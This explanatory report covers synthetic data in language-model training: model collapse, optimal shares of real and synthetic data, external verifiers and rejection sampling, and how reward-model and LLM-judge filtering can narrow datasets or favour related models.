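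How much this matters depends on the size of the floor. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a synthetic share of 10% gives a floor of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. A share of 1% gives a floor of 0.0001, which the ordinary error reaches only at a million examples. Because the floor scales with the square of the share, a small amount of decent synthetic data can remain harmless until the dataset is very large.

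The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' proof that models can keep improving with 90% synthetic data, because the synthetic data come from different sources. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the wrong rule fixed while the dataset grows, but in contaminated recursive training each new batch comes from a newer and usually better model. When Dohmatob and colleagues let the generator improve in the same way, with new real data in every round, the floor disappears over time. If half the data are synthetic, each round cuts the floor to a quarter of its previous height. The researchers still doubt that this is practical, because it takes many rounds and a large supply of labeled real data. In their simulations, five rounds did worse than training on the real half alone. For methods that rely on ever larger samples, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the sample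 size must grow faster from round to round when the estimates are biased.

Dohmatob and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 models trained on simple children's stories. The stories that served as real data were themselves written by another language model. When the researchers added synthetic stories, test loss fell more slowly as the training set grew. They expect the curves to level off eventually, but they don't report this in the main experiment.

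### Weighting real and synthetic data

If developers can tell real data from synthetic data, they can weight the two differently in training. Dohmatob and colleagues find that this doesn't help much when the generator and its bias are fixed, because with enough real data the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, reach a more favorable result for a loop in which the generator improves. In each round, the developer receives n new real samples and m synthetic samples and discards all older data, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may store it.

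Let k be n/m, the ratio of real to synthetic samples. For estimating the mean of a bell curve, the best fixed weight on the real batch is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2.

The long-run error is then w* times the error of an estimate from one real batch alone. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The same expression holds for large samples in generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. The table compares this weighting with pooling the samples. An error of 1 means the estimate is no better than one from the newest real batch alone.

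| Real to synthetic samples | Real weight when pooled | Best real weight | Error when pooled | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Synthetic data help here because they carry information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. Pooling is nearly as good as the best weighting when the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal, but it loses most of the benefit when synthetic data dominate. With 100 synthetic samples per round, the expected error in the fitted variance grows without bound if the real data's weight is below about 1%. A model can therefore escape the frozen state that Jangjoo and colleagues describe and still have an unbounded average error.

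Developers who can keep all the old real data are better off estimating from the full archive. The error of that estimate keeps falling toward zero, while the error with fixed weights and discarded data stops falling at the values in the table.

### Mixtures measured in pretraining

None of these theorems predicts the best mixture for a large language model. In practice, the synthetic text is usually a rewrite of human documents by a different and often stronger model. In the largest published comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: polished rewrites of web pages, rewrites as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters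 on topics from the crawl.

Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the crawl, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds crawl reached the same test loss five to ten times faster than the crawl alone. In a finer search, the best share of polished rewrites was consistently about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

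Kang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to estimate the irreducible loss, the level that an infinitely large model with infinite data would reach. Every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimate than the crawl alone, and the mixture with one-third polished rewrites had the lowest. *Strong Model Collapse* suggests the opposite should happen. One reason for the difference is that its theorem assumes a model is tested on the same distribution as its real training data, whereas Kang and colleagues tested theirs on a range of other texts, such as Wikipedia articles, for which raw web text isn't the ideal preparation. However, the crawl's word frequencies matched the test texts better than the synthetic text's did, so simple resemblance doesn't explain the gain.

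These experiments cover one round of training on synthetic data, and their main measure is average loss. They don't show whether a 30% share would remain safe over ten generations, or what it does to rare knowledge.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, extend the comparison to larger models and include the compute used to generate the rewrites. They used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and rewrites of it from FinePhrase. They estimate that the best share of rewrites for general text rises from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10^22 arithmetic operations, partly because rewriting takes little compute compared with training a large model. They then trained models of 22 billion parameters at that scale on data containing 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewrites. The 32% mixture had the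 lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for real text alone. (Bits per byte, like perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text.) The model trained on that mixture also predicted 10 of 16 text sources better than the model that had written the rewrites, with about a tenth as much training compute.

For mathematics and code, training on rewrites alone worked much better than training on the original pages. Loss fell from 1.33 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 in code, probably because the rewriting model had itself trained on good mathematical and programming text, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. The best real-data fraction in the final mix was therefore zero, but the rewrites still depended on human writing, both in the source pages and in the rewriter's own training.

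To limit this borrowed knowledge, Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment with only 5 billion tokens of real text, all from before 2023. The rewriter was no larger than the model trained on its output, and had itself trained on the same text plus 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. With real text alone, a 3-billion-parameter model got worse after about three passes over the data. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every budget, and the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, a rewrite takes the place of another repetition of a page the model has already seen many times, so it can be worth including even if it is worse than new human text.

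| Study | Model and real text | Synthetic text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 1 billion parameters, raw web crawl | Polished rewrites | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Same | Textbook chapters | Often under 5% in small runs, then rising |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion parameters, trillion-token scale | Synthesized documents | About 12.5% |
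| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion parameters, same scale | Synthesized documents | About 25% |
| Roberts and colleagues | 22 billion parameters, ample educational web text | Rewrites by an outside model | 32% for general text, 100% for mathematics and code |
| Roberts and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 5 billion real tokens | Rewrites by a model of the same size | 13% to 71%, rising with compute |

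The studies disagree about how model size affects the best share of synthetic data. When Kang and colleagues held the data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to larger models, high synthetic shares became less attractive, but in the two later studies the best share grows with model size or compute. Roberts and colleagues also cite a projection by Qin and colleagues that paraphrased text would stop helping above 7 billion parameters, but the Roberts result at 22 billion parameters contradicts it. The quality of the real text also matters. When Roberts and colleagues switched to DCLM, another filtered web collection, rewrites still helped, but less.

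## Checking generated data with external verifiers

The results on mixing assume that developers train on everything the generator writes. Developers can instead check each example and discard those that fail. A verifier is any outside check that accepts or rejects generated examples, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a stronger model or a person.

### Generate, verify, retrain

In rejection sampling, a model generates one or more answers to each question, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the developer trains the next model on the accepted answers. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about the weather, gives a typical set of rules. An attempt qualifies if the answer earns full marks, the model called the required tool, and the final answer has a valid format, even if the model had to repair its own faulty code. The training set includes at most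 two attempts per question so that easy questions don't crowd out the others. A model with 4 billion parameters earned full marks with the required tool in 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for a model with 27 billion.

What acceptance establishes depends on the kind of verifier.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | The final answer matches | The reasoning, or the known answer |
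| Unit tests | The code works on the tested inputs | Behavior on all other inputs |
| Rule checks, such as a word limit | The text has the required form | Anything the text claims |
| Proof checker or logic solver | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | The translation of the question into formal language |
| Retrieval against sources | The answer agrees with the retrieved document | The document itself |
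| Stronger model | That model found no fault | Errors that the stronger model also misses |

In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a teacher model translates reasoning problems into formulas for a logic solver. The verifier graded 10,785 of 14,307 attempts as gold, 464 as silver and 2,995 as rejects, and the other 63 failed for technical reasons. *FinHopper* (2026) checks generated finance questions by retrieving the evidence again, using only the question's text, and comparing the result with the proposed answer. If they disagree, the pipeline generates a new question.

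Developers often start with checks that are certain and need little computation, then run those that are fallible and need more. *CRAFT* (2026) first rejects code that doesn't run, then output that lacks the requested figures, and finally uses a group of language models to check whether the code matches the request. These checks reduced more than 100,000 attempts to 15,100.

When no exact test exists, the stronger model may be the only verifier. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to judge 4,413 records of simulated agent work, and the model rejected 1,542. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, made the same decision on 91 of 100 randomly sampled records. The choice of judge therefore mattered little, but both models could still be wrong about records on which they agreed.

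### Why an outside check adds information

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, which an ordinary program can compute exactly. The network learned from 200,000 examples, and its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When the researchers used beam search to keep 50 candidate answers, at least one candidate was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. But the network often could not identify the accurate candidates, and the one it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2% of matrices.

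A model trained on all of this output would learn nothing about eigenvalues that the first network hadn't already learned. An accept-or-reject verdict adds at most one bit of information per answer, but unlike the network's confidence, which depends only on what it has learned, that bit depends on the true eigenvalues. A verifier can provide this information even if it can't solve the problem itself, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

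### What filtering does to a dataset

Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time, and the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 665 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted answers are right. If it passed half of the wrong answers, about 82% of the accepted answers would be right.

| Generator is right | Wrong answers passed | Output accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
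|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 69.5% | 96% |
| 70% | 50% | 81.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 50% | 54.5% | 17% |

The lower rows describe a topic that the generator finds hard. The better verifier accepts only 18.5% of the output on this topic, compared with 69.5% on the easier one. If the two topics began with equal numbers of questions, the hard one makes up 21% of the accepted data. If developers drew the next round's questions from the accepted data, and the success rates stayed the same, its share would fall to 7% after the second round and 2% after the third. Filtering can therefore cause the kind of loss in the tails of the distribution that keeping human data is meant to prevent.

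Generating about four times as many answers on the hard topic would restore its share, but nearly half of them would be wrong. The hard data would be as clean as the easy data only if the verifier passed no more than about one wrong answer in 200.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) measured a similar effect in reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Only 421 of 1,000 traces reached the right answer. Rejecting the others removed most of the long attempts at difficult problems and reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

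### The threshold theorem

How good does a verifier have to be? Feng and colleagues answer this for a task with two possible labels. Let p be the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted examples becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

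and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. The condition just means that right labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted data, that is, (1 − p)φ > pψ. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. With the better verifier from the example, it is about 90%, so even the hard topic, with 51% right answers after filtering, is on the safe side.

This guarantee is much weaker with finite data. In simulations with a weak verifier, Feng and colleagues got better results from about 10,000 accepted examples than from larger sets. The theorem also treats errors much like random label flips, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A real generator may make the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, and a majority of right answers on other questions won't correct that.

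To test the theory, Feng and colleagues had the eigenvalue network label up to 10 million new matrices and trained new networks on the results. Without verification, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original amount, produced a network worse than the generator, which is how they defined model collapse. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

They also tried noisy verifiers, which kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The new network matched the generator when p* was about 0.65, so the verifier could pass slightly more than half of the wrong answers. The theorem is stricter, allowing only about a quarter of the wrong answers through for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. The results probably differ because wrong eigenvalues are scattered, so they don't reinforce one another as wrong labels do when there are only two possible labels.

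Their second experiment shows that a better writer isn't always a better verifier. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. One selector kept the eighth of the generated summaries that most closely matched the professional ones. Training on these gave a higher score than training on the whole set of human summaries. Another selector, a fine-tuned Llama-3, wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but keeping the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability worked about as well as random selection.

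Llama-2 was better than Llama-3 at selecting from Llama-2's output, and the model retrained on Llama-2's selections beat the original. This is consistent with the eigenvalue result because Llama-2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries. The additional articles were new information, and Llama-2 tended to keep the easy ones.

### Convergence to the verifier's estimate

A biased verifier can help at first and do harm later. Yi and colleagues analyze this in linear regression with true weights θ*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θc, which it never reveals. It accepts a generated data point (x, y) if

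|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

so the label y must be close enough to the value that θc predicts. A smaller r makes the verifier more selective, and σc allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*.

After one round of generating, filtering and retraining, the expected squared error has three parts:

- **Synthetic variance** comes from the random noise in the generated sample. It shrinks in proportion to the number of accepted examples.
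- **Verification variance** is what remains of the random error in the first model. Filtering reduces this because points that reflect the first model's errors are more likely to fail the check.
- **Verification bias** is the shift toward the verifier's estimate.

Retraining improves the model when the reduction in variance is larger than the added bias and noise. In a simulation with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, retraining helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when the bias was large, as the theory predicts.

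Repeated rounds move the model toward the verifier. If θ(k) is the estimate after k rounds, its expected squared distance from θc is at most

ρ^(2k) · (starting squared distance) + noise,

where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, and the model then converges to θc. Selectivity affects the speed but not the end point. Without a verifier there is no such pull, and errors accumulate as they do under replacement.

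Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.25, then 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.1 in two rounds, then rises toward 0.5. A developer who stopped testing after two rounds would conclude that the loop works well. The original data no longer affect the end point, as Jangjoo and colleagues also found for models whose only safeguard is a prior.

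Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a filter to create this kind of pull. The filter learns from samples that a person or machine has labeled as good, so it pulls the model toward whatever those labels favor. They claim convergence even with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that the random noise shrinks to zero, which ordinarily requires the sample size to grow.

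Yi and colleagues also tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the verifier. For each digit, it kept the 10% of images that looked most real, because ranking all the digits together would have favored those that are easiest to draw. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The best retrained model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Image quality deteriorated badly when the model was retrained without a verifier.

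However, the verifier in the best run had itself trained on all 60,000 real images. The experiment therefore shows that yes-or-no verdicts can pass on much of what a verifier has learned from real data, but it doesn't show that 500 images are enough. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Even the best run leveled off. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited variety of the first 500 images and partly to the verifier rejecting too many of the less common forms.

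In their language experiment, they first fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a collection of news articles and summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles, and the researchers kept for training the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. The model improved for several rounds and then leveled off. Without filtering, its score fluctuated around the starting level, so there was no collapse for the verifier to prevent. Like the best selector in Feng and colleagues' news experiment, this verifier relied on human-written references to choose the training data. Both experiments also used the same word-overlap score for selection and testing, which may exaggerate the gain.

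### Weak tests

Developers increasingly use language models to write verifiers, but these verifiers often reject correct outputs. *VerifierBench* (2026) ran verifiers written by several models on 1,566 correct outputs. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted 1,012, rejected 545 and gave no usable verdict on the other nine. Some verifiers rejected every output they received.

Rejecting correct answers reduces the quantity of accepted data more than its accuracy. If the verifier in the earlier example passed 65% of correct answers instead of 95%, the accepted data would still be 94% correct, but the developer would keep less than half of the output. Rejections that follow a pattern are a bigger danger. For example, a verifier that can't handle one valid style of code will remove that style from the training data.

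A verifier that passes bad work damages accuracy directly, and a developer may not notice unless they look for it. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted all 45 valid records in a test set. When the developers planted errors in valid records, the verifier at first caught only 57% to 80% of them. After they repaired the gaps, it caught 98%. That figure may be too favorable for new kinds of error, because the developers had used planted errors to find the gaps.

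### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Even a perfect answer check provides little information about the reasoning behind the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial grade-school math problems for which a program can check every step. They trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

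| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, slightly more than half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A wrong quantity can have the right value by chance, which is more likely here than in ordinary math because every number in these problems is between 0 and 22. The model is also very small, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the figures to leading systems. Still, the pattern is a problem for rejection sampling because a correct answer is the least reliable sign of valid reasoning on the hardest problems, where few examples pass the answer check anyway.

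*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on 784 medical questions a model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of faulty reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter that checks only final answers would have accepted all of these traces.

When a generator can't solve a problem, a common shortcut is to show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, kept the generator, problems and filter the same and changed only whether the generator was given the answer. A strong reasoning model became much less accurate after training on its own answer-guided traces, even though every trace had passed the filter. They recommend generating the reasoning without showing the answer.

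Another option is to repair failed attempts. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had a second model compare a solver's work with a human-written solution. When the solver got stuck, the system cut its trace back to the last useful step and added a hint, making it more explicit if the solver remained stuck. Because the second model's verdicts varied, a finished solution entered the dataset only if that model accepted it in all of several repeated checks.

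On 2,500 competition problems, the solver alone produced 768 accepted traces, and hints added 1,362 more. Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the same student on different versions of the data. On recent American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) papers, it scored 60.6% after training on all the solver's unaided traces, 59.9% with only the accepted ones, and 64.4% with the repaired set after some faulty examples were removed. Repair kept hard problems that rejection sampling would have dropped, but it required a reference solution for each one.

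### Whether filtering for correct answers helps

In *OpenThoughts*, one of the largest open studies of reasoning data, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested filters for generated answers. For each comparison, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. The model trained on a random half of the math answers averaged 41.6 across math, code and science tests, compared with 40.0 for the model trained on math answers that passed a GPT model's check. Some filters did slightly better for code and science data, but none clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers, and the final pipeline did not filter answers.

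In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated 16 traces for each of 3,000 math problems, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on the right ones. When only 512 correct traces were available, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the supply of correct traces grew. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student model mainly learns how to organize its work, using knowledge it already has. Problem difficulty may also play a part, since wrong traces come more often from hard problems.

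Other studies also suggest that traces with wrong answers can be useful training data. In *Hint Tuning*, a model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct traces. However, the gap may be due to the larger training set or to chance, since the exam has only 30 problems. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), replacing about 10,000 wrong traces with correct ones hardly changed performance, and model graders judged most of the steps in the wrong traces to be correct.

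Different training targets may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues' result that unverified data fail. In the eigenvalue task, the target is the answer itself, so a wrong answer leaves little of value, whereas a reasoning trace may contain thousands of useful tokens before one mistake. The reasoning studies also cover a single round of training, usually with a capable teacher, and measure success on problems, so they don't show that errors would stay harmless over repeated rounds or in documents meant to teach facts.

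### Practice in open models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, applies this reasoning to pretraining. The developers deliberately left most of the about 10 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens unverified. They didn't compare math solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. In their view, each token is a separate training example, so "2+2=5" adds one bad example among many good ones, while discarding the whole document would reduce variety. They did remove text with widespread defects, such as endless loops and answers that broke off early.

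Even these simple filters affect topics unevenly. Questions about prime numbers and factors made up 4% of the math problems but accounted for 59% to 70% of the solutions the developers discarded for being too long.

The team used verifiers where checking was easy or the target was narrow. For 8.6 million documents about following instructions, a program confirmed requirements such as word counts and forbidden words. For 8.1 million tutoring dialogues, a model acting as the teacher saw the reference answer and decided when the student had succeeded. The dialogues grew longer when the teacher used less computation. The team has not checked whether this was because the student made more mistakes or because the teacher failed to recognize correct answers. Verifiers also score results in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward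 success.

Fine-tuning data usually get stricter checks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) required both coherent reasoning and a reliable answer, and kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples (58%). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes filters for malformed and repetitive traces across a fine-tuning set of more than 18 million samples.

Leaving pretraining data unverified is easiest to justify when errors are scattered. If a generator makes the same mistake whenever a subject comes up, the wrong tokens are no longer a small minority in that context, and more data from the same generator will reinforce the mistake.

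## Filtering by reward models and language-model judges

Stories and advice have no answer key, so a filter for them has to score quality instead of checking correctness. One option is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. It assigns each text a single number, the reward. Another is a language-model judge, an ordinary language model prompted to grade each text against a description of good text, often from 1 to 5.

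The pipeline then keeps the best of several answers to each prompt, the top share of the whole set, or everything scoring above a threshold. *M-DaQ* (2025) describes a case in which a strong commercial model graded Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Only about 9,000 examples scored at least 4.5, but training on those alone produced a model that followed instructions better.

### What filtering gains

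Raw synthetic data is often poor. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that, in a pipeline generating requests for software tools, roughly 20% to 50% of the output at some stages was unusable until the developers tightened their judges and filters. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which used generated questions about images for training, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 58.8% on one benchmark and from 73.0% to 72.2% on another. Filtering also helps with human text. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from web pages with an educational score of at least 3.5 than from unfiltered pages.

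Most of this benefit may come from removing the worst text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied classifiers that score web pages by their resemblance to a trusted set, and found that they improved training because they discarded bad pages, not because the pages they kept resembled the trusted set. If this also holds for judges, a mild filter could provide much of the gain, and a strict one would mainly choose among acceptable texts.

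### Why repeated selection narrows the data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes repeated rounds of selection and retraining. In each round, the model generates K candidates, a person or reward model picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a text x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. If the rewards of two candidates differ by 0.5, the better one is picked 62% of the time.

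If K is very large and each model reproduces its training data perfectly, one round changes the probability of a text to

p(next)(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^r over the current model's output. Because Z is the same for every text, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the ratio between two texts by e^0.5, or 1.65. Suppose formal and chatty answers are equally common and the judge scores formal ones 0.5 higher. After one round the ratio is 1.65 to 1. After ten rounds it is e^5, or about 148 to 1, and fewer than 1% of the answers are chatty. Each choice was sensible by the judge's standard, but the style has almost disappeared.

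In the long run, only the texts with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions, so variety that doesn't affect the score is preserved. Smaller pools slow the process, because with K candidates in a pool, a text can become at most K times as common in one round. With pairs of candidates, ten rounds in the same example give a ratio of about 14 to 1.

Mixing in real data at every round limits the drift. If a tenth of each training set is real, every text keeps at least a tenth of its frequency in the real data, however low its score. If the real data are evenly split between formal and chatty answers, the split in the example with large K settles at about 88 to 12 with 10% real data and 61 to 39 with 50%. Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how common a text can become, which applies when the selected share of the training data is below 1/K. With four candidates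 and a selected share of 20%, no text becomes more than four times as common as in the real data.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and a selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, the model eventually produced almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely, the classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. With two-thirds real data in every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and leveled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found on the same images that a small share of real data may not be enough if someone manipulates the selection.

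A single round of filtering can also remove a lot of variety. In *SPARQ* (2025), Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues generated math problems and had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each one 16 times. They kept the problems it solved in 10% to 90% of attempts, which averaged about a quarter of the total. For their simplest generation method, the first 100,000 problems covered about 4,250 combinations of mathematical skills before filtering and 2,000 afterward. Keeping any quarter of the problems would have caused some of that loss, and many of the discarded problems may have been impossible to solve. This filter measured difficulty, but a judge's cutoff can reduce coverage in the same way.

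### Text that filters score too low

Filters remove some good text that is unusual in form. A perplexity filter, for example, drops documents to which a small language model assigns low probability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this removes minority dialects and low-resource languages, since a small model trained on little text in a dialect assigns it probabilities as low as those it assigns to noise. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), toxicity filters disproportionately flag text by or about minority groups as harmful.

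Language-model judges make similar mistakes. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini graded web text line by line, and the filtered data made training more efficient. But the judge sometimes labeled mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic, so the researchers corrected some labels by hand. A filter may also learn a feature unrelated to quality. One classifier in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gave higher scores to short texts because the examples in its trusted set were short.

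Judges can also create differences between answers that people consider equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and judges agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. The lower agreement on answers of similar quality is partly a statistical effect, because correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows. But a filter still has to rank such answers, and in Ferbach and colleagues' model even a small, arbitrary gap grows with every round.

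The same paper is better known for claiming that different models produce strikingly similar text. For each of 100 requests, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models. They converted the answers to vectors and measured how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

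Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these numbers show. Two answers to the same request will share words and a topic. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither study has a matched set of human answers for comparison. In a new sample of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. A judge that prefers the river metaphor would remove those rarer images first.

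### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor text from models related to it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge comparisons between the students. Their leakage score measures by what percentage a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. A score of 23.6%, for example, could mean that a student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other judge.

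| Relation between judge and data generator | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, so leakage isn't inevitable. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on questions with definite answers, such as math.

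The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Adjusting a judge's scores with a separate calibration set also reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but prompting the judge to avoid bias did not help.

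Li and colleagues measured leakage when evaluating finished models, not when filtering training data. But if two texts are equally good and a judge picks the related one 62% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.5, as in the example of formal and chatty answers. Repeated filtering could then amplify a modest preference for one model family until that family's style dominates the dataset. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out another danger when the generator and judge share the same weights, because their biases correlate and the loop can reinforce confident mistakes.

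Other studies disagree about the size of the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names made little difference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families raised the win rates of related models by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge lowered its own family's by 2.8%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong family preference among its three judges. A developer therefore has to measure the bias for each combination of judge and generator, preferably against human ratings, since a related model's text may actually be better.

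### Thresholds and quotas

How a pipeline uses the scores matters as much as the judge. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are formal and half are chatty. Scores average 7.5 for the formal texts and 7.0 for the chatty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Selection rule | Share of data kept | Average score | Chatty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 7.3 | 50% |
| Top 10% overall | 10% | 9.1 | 29% |
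| All texts scoring at least 6 | 89% | 7.5 | 47% |
| Top 10% of each style | 10% | 9.0 | 50% |

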